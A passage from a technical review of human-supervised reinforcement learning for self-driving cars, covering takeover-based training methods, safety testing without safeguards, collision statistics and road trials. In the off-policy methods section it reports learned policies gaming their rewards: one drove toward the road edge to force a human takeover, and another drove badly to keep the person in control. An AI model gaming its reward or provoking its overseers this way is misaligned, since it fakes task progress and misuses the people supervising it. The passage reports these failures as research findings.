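The comparison is also hard to interpret because Tan and colleagues do not state whether the other controllers had the safety rule. They credit the rule with some of the reduction in collision force, so it was apparently active during testing. The simulation models the tip of the endoscope but not the flexible shaft behind it, and its tissue does not deform. Testing on a single simulated colon also gives little evidence about patients with different anatomy.

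### Off-policy methods that need less human time

Both PPO systems replay human actions in an update that assumes the policy chose them. Off-policy methods don't need that assumption. Three such methods, from overlapping teams, learn to drive without a reward in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. Each learns from less than about an hour of supervision. The learner trains on one set of 50 scenes and then drives alone on another 50.

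Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced HACO. It trains a value estimate to be higher for the person's action than for the action the person rejected, then trains the policy to choose actions with high values. It also gives the policy a cost on the first step of each takeover:

$$C = 1 - \cos(a^{\pi}, a^{H})$$

The cosine compares the directions of the two actions, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the actions are opposite and the cost is 2. If the policy has already begun to brake when the person takes over, the cost is 0, however gently it was braking. A late takeover therefore doesn't penalise a policy that is already correcting its own mistake.

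Li and colleagues tested two changes to this cost, each in a single run. When they replaced it with a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the car learned to stay at its starting point. When they removed it, the car learned to make the person take over by driving straight for the edge of the road. The full method reached a success rate of 83% after 30,000 steps (about 50 minutes), and the person controlled 8,316 of those steps. The trained cars drove cautiously and often gave way at junctions, probably because the people who took over had usually slowed down.

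In 2023, Peng, Mo and colleagues presented a simpler method in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. During a takeover, it trains the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the rejected action towards −1:

$$J = \big(Q(s,a^{H}) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a^{\pi}) + 1\big)^2$$

Steps without a takeover have no label and get their values from the states they lead to. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an action that leads to a state with a value of 1 has a value of 0.99. When Peng and colleagues stopped values from propagating in this way, the success rate fell from 86% to 22%.

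In the first attempt, an ordinary reward of +1 for every step under human control taught the policy to drive badly, because that kept the person in control. Giving the rejected action a reward of −1 was not possible because the car never carried that action out, so its outcome was unknown.

The method also uses a policy without random exploration, because participants found random actions tiring to watch and hard to correct. In CARLA, this version completed 73% of routes, compared with 20% for a version with a random policy. This is hard to do with PPO, which learns by comparing the different actions a random policy tries. A designer can reduce the randomness while a person is supervising, but the policy then explores less.

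The input device also mattered. With a gamepad, the person had to drive for 7,400 of 40,000 steps and the policy reached 92%. With a keyboard, the person had to drive for 14,600 steps and the policy reached 86%.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, reduced the person's work further by showing them where the car is heading. Once a second, the program predicts the path the car would take over the next ten steps if it repeated its current action, and draws it on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over for those ten steps.

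The program then assumes that the person's correction would also have been better than the policy's action in the next few predicted states. For each such state *s̃*, it adds the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(a^{H}\mid\tilde s) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(a^{\pi}\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in probability. The loss falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely than its own. The policy thus learns from dangerous states that the car never had to enter, which an ordinary imitation loss does not cover.

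The method depends on how far ahead the correction remains valid. Predicting four steps ahead worked best in MetaDrive. With fewer steps, the program missed dangerous states, and with more, it recommended corrections that no longer suited the situation.

With real people supervising, this method reached 76% in a 12-minute session of 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 2,900. Under the same conditions, Proxy Value Propagation reached 46% with 4,900 human steps, and HACO reached 11% with 6,300. The preference loss needs only the policy's own probabilities, so a designer could add it to PPO in place of a plain imitation loss, but Cai and colleagues did not test that.

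*Human as AI Mentor* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) also extended HACO, by adding a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. With one experienced driver overseeing it, the method succeeded in 85% of test drives after 30,000 steps, compared with 83% for HACO. It disturbed following traffic much less often, at a rate of 0.0023 compared with 0.038.

These success rates depend heavily on who runs the experiment and how. HACO reached 83% in Li and colleagues' own study, but Peng and colleagues measured 36% with a steering wheel, 14% with a keyboard and 0% with a gamepad. Proxy Value Propagation reached 86% with drivers who had practised until they completed at least ten successful episodes. It reached only 17% after half as many steps in Xue, An and Yan's experiment, which involved inexperienced students and control delays. Human skill and working conditions may therefore matter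 more than Shi and colleagues' results with six drivers suggest.

### Reading the MetaDrive comparison

Peng and colleagues also compared their method with PPO and other learners that had no overseer. The safety cost rises by 1 for each collision. The figures for Proxy Value Propagation come from its keyboard experiment, and the per-1,000-step column is calculated from Peng and colleagues' totals.

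| Method | Training steps | Safety cost in training | Cost per 1,000 steps | Cost per test episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 24.3 | 3.41 | 69% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 (14,600 human) | 77 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |

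PPO's total safety cost was over 300 times that of Proxy Value Propagation. PPO also trained for 25 times as many steps, so its cost per step was about 13 times as high. TD3, which trained without human intervention, had slightly fewer collisions per step than Proxy Value Propagation. That comparison favours TD3, because its average includes hundreds of thousands of steps after it had learned to drive, while the human-supervised Proxy Value Propagation run covers only early training. The total matters more to someone sitting in the car, and it was clearly lower with Proxy Value Propagation.

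TD3 and SAC both had a lower safety cost in testing than the controller trained with human supervision, although TD3 reached its destination less often. The human demonstrations had a safety cost of 0.39 per episode and a success rate of 97%, so a learner that copied them perfectly would still have had collisions.

PPO also looks poor in the table for a reason unrelated to supervision. The reward gives it little incentive to avoid collisions. The car gets about 1 point for each metre of progress, and Peng and colleagues' appendix gives the collision penalty as 1 point in one place and 5 in another, so the car can make up for a collision by driving one to five metres. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer than half as many collisions as PPO in training but completed fewer routes.

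The PPO results are also old, as the PPO and PPO-Lagrangian rows are identical to those in Li and colleagues' 2022 paper. Huang and colleagues report similar totals of 27,510 and 15,460. One million steps is also a short run for PPO, compared with CaRL's 300 million. The comparison therefore shows how much harm a standard PPO set-up did while learning in this simulator, but gives little evidence of how well PPO can eventually drive.

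### When PPO is still the better choice

PPO suits tasks with a fast and accurate simulator, where collisions during training do no harm. It can then run for hundreds of millions of steps, and its need for fresh data matters less. The supervised methods are designed to produce a usable policy from tens of thousands of steps.

PPO is also an option for tasks where nobody can demonstrate the right action, because it can learn from a reward for the task and a penalty each time a person stops the robot. Peng and colleagues state that their method does not apply to such tasks, and that it assumes people are attentive and always act well.

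A trustworthy reward is another reason to prefer PPO or another reward-based learner, because agents that copy people tend to pick up their habits, such as the excessive caution of HACO's cars. In the MetaDrive comparison, SAC earned an average return of 387, compared with 348 for the human demonstrations and 354 for Proxy Value Propagation. PPO earned only 335, so this result supports learning from a reward more than it supports PPO.

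The off-policy methods look like the better starting point for training on a real machine with a person ready to take over. They can reuse each correction many times, and their sessions lasted between 12 minutes and about an hour. The evidence is indirect, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues compared their systems with these methods, and PPO had no overseer in the MetaDrive experiments. A fair test would give PPO with masking and imitation the same people, tasks and number of human steps as the off-policy methods.

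Designers can also use both kinds of method on one project. For their simulated experiments, Cai and colleagues trained an expert driver with PPO-Lagrangian for 20 million steps and used it in place of the human overseer. They could then compare versions of their method many times, and they needed people only for the final comparison.

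## Testing the trained controller without its overseer

Safety figures recorded during training with an overseer measure the policy and the overseer together. To test the policy alone, the designer freezes its parameters and runs it in a simulator with no overseer, blocker, safety module or handwritten braking rule. The policy should also choose actions in the test the same way it will in the finished car. If the car will always take the mean of the policy's action distribution, the test should do the same, because sampling from the distribution would test a different controller.

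A policy trained with a safeguard may never learn about the hazard. Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot on a grid that must reach a treasure across a volcanic crater. A four-move path passes beside the crater, and an eight-move path avoids the most dangerous square. When trained without protection, the robot may fall in so often that it settles for the long path. A *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions, lets it find the short path, but the policy does not learn that stepping towards the crater is dangerous. If the policy still gives that step a probability of 10%, the robot is safe with the shield but falls in on about one trip in ten without it.

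Dey and colleagues try to remedy this by recording each action the shield blocks, with a penalty attached. They use PPO to train a second policy on these blocked actions and the ordinary data, then train the main policy to copy it in the states where the shield intervened. They report fewer failures during training, but the shield was on then, so this does not show how the policy behaves without it. Behaviour with and without an overseer can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues' drone, when trained without imitation, flew acceptably only under its overseer.

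Removing the safety driver on a road would expose people to the mistakes the test is meant to find, so the unaided test should be run in a simulator. In later road tests with a safety driver, the designer can count every takeover as a failure unless a review shows that the policy did not cause it.

### Recording reward and safety events separately

For each drive, the program should record the return from the true reward, the return from the shaping terms, and safety events such as collisions and leaving the road. Knox and colleagues recommend using the true return as the main measure of performance where possible. The invented figures below show how the sum of the two returns can mislead.

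| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 60 | 75 |
| Shaping return | 30 | 10 |
| Total return | 90 | 85 |
| Collisions per 1,000 drives | 12 | 4 |
| Unfinished drives per 1,000 | 5 | 20 |

PPO maximises total reward, so policy A looks better on the training curve. Policy B does better on the outcomes people want and has a third as many collisions, but it leaves more drives unfinished. Unfinished drives therefore need to be counted separately. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this in tests of a self-driving van, classifying each trial as a success, a safety violation (the safety driver had to intervene) or a stagnation (the van stayed safe but did not complete the task in time).

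The designer should repeat the training several times, not just the test, because PPO can produce a good policy in one run and a bad one in the next. In their simulated experiments, Huang and colleagues trained each adapted policy once and tested it three times. One policy succeeded on exactly 20% of routes in all three tests. They point out that the spread between tests measures the reliability of the test, not of the training, so a second training run could give a very different figure.

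The test situations must also be new to the policy. Huang and colleagues' ten main test routes were new, but they were in the same simulated town as the training routes. Such a test can show whether the policy memorised the training routes, but not whether it can handle a different kind of junction.

If the designer tests several policies and picks the best, the chosen policy needs a second test on new situations, because the selection biases its first result. Suppose ten policies each crash on 5% of drives and the designer tests each on 100 drives. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will crash on two drives or fewer, and the designer would then report a crash rate of 2% or less for a policy whose true rate is 5%.

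### Testing again with the safeguards on

The next test restores the safeguards that the finished car will have. Both tests are necessary because very different systems can have the same collision rate. Suppose one car gets into danger once every 100 km and its safeguard misses one case in 100, while another gets into danger once every 5,000 km and its safeguard misses half the cases. Both cars crash once every 10,000 km. If the safeguards stop working, the first car crashes every 100 km and the second every 5,000 km.

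Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, compare a policy with and without a learned safeguard. They leave the original driving policy, π, unchanged and add a correction, δ:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The gate *g* is 0 while the original policy can keep the car safe indefinitely, so the car drives exactly as before. The gate opens when the original policy would eventually crash but a correction could still return the car to a state that policy can handle. PPO trains the correction, and the learner scores higher the sooner the car returns to such a state.

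In 1,708 simulated nuPlan scenarios, the safeguard reduced safety incidents by 48%. Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe if every disturbance leaves it in a state the original policy can handle or one from which it can recover. The proof requires exact knowledge of these states, but the program estimates them with neural networks. Some of the remaining incidents may come from errors in these estimates, and others from situations from which the car cannot recover.

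Their work also points to a weakness in many safeguards, which check whether an action is dangerous but not whether the policy can cope with the situation after the intervention. For example, a car that brakes to avoid a collision may end up blocking a junction. The test should therefore continue until the policy has driven safely by itself for some time after each intervention.

The designer also has to test how the safeguards fail. In Dey and colleagues' system, the robot proposes another action each time the shield rejects one, but after a set number of rejections the program carries out the first proposal anyway. Huang and colleagues' van brakes automatically if the camera stops sending images, the policy produces an invalid output or the van leaves a permitted area. A test can trigger each of these conditions.

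### How much driving a safety claim needs

A test without any collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. If a car has λ collisions per kilometre on average, and they occur independently, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e<sup>−λn</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

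Suppose the acceptable limit is one collision per 500,000 km, which is nearly seven times the distance a sober 16- to 17-year-old drives per collision, based on Knox and colleagues' figures. The car then has to drive 3 × 500,000 = 1.5 million km without a collision. At an average of 50 km/h, that takes 30,000 hours, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. The required distance rises if collisions occur.

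| Collisions in the test | Upper bound on the rate | Distance needed to show fewer than one per 500,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 2.4 million km |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 3.1 million km |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 3.9 million km |

A car only slightly better than the limit will probably fail the shortest test, which requires 1.5 million km without a collision. A car that crashes once every million kilometres on average, half as often as the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that crashes once every 5 million km has a 74% chance. The designer should set the test's length and the number of collisions allowed in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

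The calculation also assumes that the policy and the driving conditions stay the same. If the policy is updated, testing starts again unless the designer can show that the old results still apply. A million kilometres of motorway driving gives little information about city junctions. Repeating the same 50 simulated scenes thousands of times does not provide thousands of independent tests.

### What simulation can replace

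Simulation makes it practical to cover the distance. If 128 simulators run at normal speed with the car averaging 10 m/s, they cover 1.5 million km in two weeks. They can also repeat a rare hazard with and without each safeguard, and the policy can crash without hurting anyone. But the resulting bound applies only to the simulated traffic, sensors and vehicle, which may differ from the real ones.

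Huang and colleagues measured part of this problem in CARLA by replacing the simulator's idealised inputs and controls with ones a real van could use. Their original policy received a perfect overhead map of the road and its users, and controlled the steering and pedals directly. The new version received a map reconstructed from a single camera image, and output a path curvature and a speed for a conventional controller to carry out.

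| Version tested in CARLA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect map and direct control | 57% |
| Perfect map and new controls | 37% |
| Camera-based map and new controls, with further training | 27% |
| Camera-based map and direct control, without further training | 20% |

The areas that the camera-based map marked as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights overlapped with the true ones by less than 1%. The 27% version ran a red light in 13 of 30 test drives and collided in nine. A designer who tested only with the perfect map would have missed most of these failures, so the simulator should reproduce the real sensors' faults in the policy's inputs.

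Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a policy can lose when it moves to a real vehicle. One part of the limit is

$$\frac{2\,R_{\max}\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward in one step and *d* measures how much the real observations differ from those in training, on a scale from 0 to 1. With their discount factor of 0.98, a difference of only 0.01 gives a possible loss of 50 times the largest reward. That is already the most a policy could earn in total, so the theorem identifies sources of error but cannot replace a test on the vehicle.

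The designer can first test the policy without letting it control anything. Huang and colleagues fed recorded camera images from the van to their policy and checked whether its chosen speed changed near hazards. The speed dropped by 0.7 km/h at an obstacle and by 2.4 km/h in a scene with a stop sign and a pedestrian. They treat this only as a check that the policy reacts, because its choices could not affect the next image. Those reductions would not stop a car, so passing this check is little evidence that the policy is safe.

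Running the same task in the simulator and on the vehicle gives a more direct comparison. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle learned to avoid obstacles in a simulated corridor and then drove in the real one at up to 0.3 m/s. It avoided the obstacles in every real trial, but it began its manoeuvres at different points and its path varied more from side to side. The paper presents the change in timing as evidence that the policy had not memorised one steering pattern. These differences also show that the simulator did not predict the vehicle's path exactly, which would matter more at higher speeds or in tighter gaps.

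### Disengagements and collisions

During road tests, a *disengagement* occurs when the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes control. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies to report disengagements, and people often compared companies by the distance driven per disengagement. Knox and colleagues explain that this comparison is misleading because it does not account for how difficult the roads were, which software the car was running, or how serious the outcome would have been without the takeover.

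Distance per disengagement also depends on the safety driver. A cautious driver takes over more often, which lowers this distance but may prevent collisions. The table gives invented results for the same policy with two safety drivers, each supervising 100,000 km.

| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 200 | 20 |
| Collisions | 1 | 4 |
| Distance per disengagement | 500 km | 5,000 km |
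| Distance per collision | 100,000 km | 25,000 km |

The policy looks ten times better with the relaxed driver when judged by disengagements, but the collision figures suggest that this driver intervenes too late. If the distance per disengagement and the distance per collision both increase on similar roads, the policy has probably improved. If only the distance per disengagement increases, the drivers may have become more tolerant.

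Collisions are too rare to allow a quick comparison, though. If the underlying rates were equal, five collisions would still split four to one or more unevenly in 38% of cases. Distance per collision also measures the policy and the safety driver together. To estimate what the policy would have done alone, the designer can recreate each takeover in a simulator and let the policy continue.

California has now dropped the measure. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must instead report takeovers made in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This removes much of a cautious driver's effect on the count, but someone has to decide which takeovers qualify. If a policy misjudges a gap while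 its equipment works normally, the error may not clearly count as a malfunction, so a designer should still record every takeover.

The new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also require data on distance travelled, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Companies must test with a safety driver first, then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment. Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) for light vehicles. Even without a collision, that distance shows only that the collision rate is below about one per 27,000 km. The rest of the evidence must come from the *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe.

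### Reinforcement learning on real vehicles

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), is the clearest recent example of reinforcement learning in cars on public roads. Tesla's *Article 39* describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. According to the release notes for version 14.3, Tesla upgraded a reinforcement-learning stage of the training. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) dates the release to April.

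According to the notes reproduced in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla added rewards for "better proactive safety" to improve how the car handles small animals, and trained it on difficult traffic-light examples from customers' cars. Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) lists the same reinforcement-learning upgrade in the notes for version 14.3.8, released in August.

These statements show that reinforcement learning contributes to a system in everyday use, but not how much it contributes to safety. They do not name the algorithm or give the reward weights, so outsiders cannot calculate an indifference point from them. A human driver supervises the car and takes over when needed, so its record on the road does not show how the policy would drive alone.

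Academic teams disclose more but test far less. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle learned from human takeovers using H-DSAC, a variant of SAC. It drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps and needed frequent takeovers. By 80,000 steps, it could complete its training route without intervention, and it then drove a second route that included a stationary vehicle. This is close to a test without the overseer, because the trained vehicle finished without human help. But it shows only that the policy can complete a route, not how often it would fail.

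Huang and colleagues tested their policies on a full-size electric van on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, on a single day in December 2025. They had trained the policies with SAC in CARLA, with no training on real roads. A safety driver was ready to take over, and a separate safety program limited the speed to 15 km/h and the distance from the lane centre to 0.8 metres. The van succeeded in 18 of 20 trials of following another car, 16 of 20 of avoiding a stationary obstacle, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign.

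These rates are much higher than the 27% in CARLA because the tasks were easier. Each street trial presented one hazard at low speed, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals. Huang and colleagues call the street trials a proof of concept and warn against comparing them with the simulation results. There were also few trials. The safety driver intervened in four of the 20 stop-sign trials, which is compatible with a true intervention rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

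The van trials also compared two rewards on a real road, which is rare. Both rewards used CLIP, and the one from *DriveVLM-RL* added a larger vision-language model's assessment of risky scenes. At the stop sign, the policy trained without that addition needed an intervention in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 4 for the other policy. Chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the van ran only one policy trained with each reward, so variation between training runs could explain part of it.
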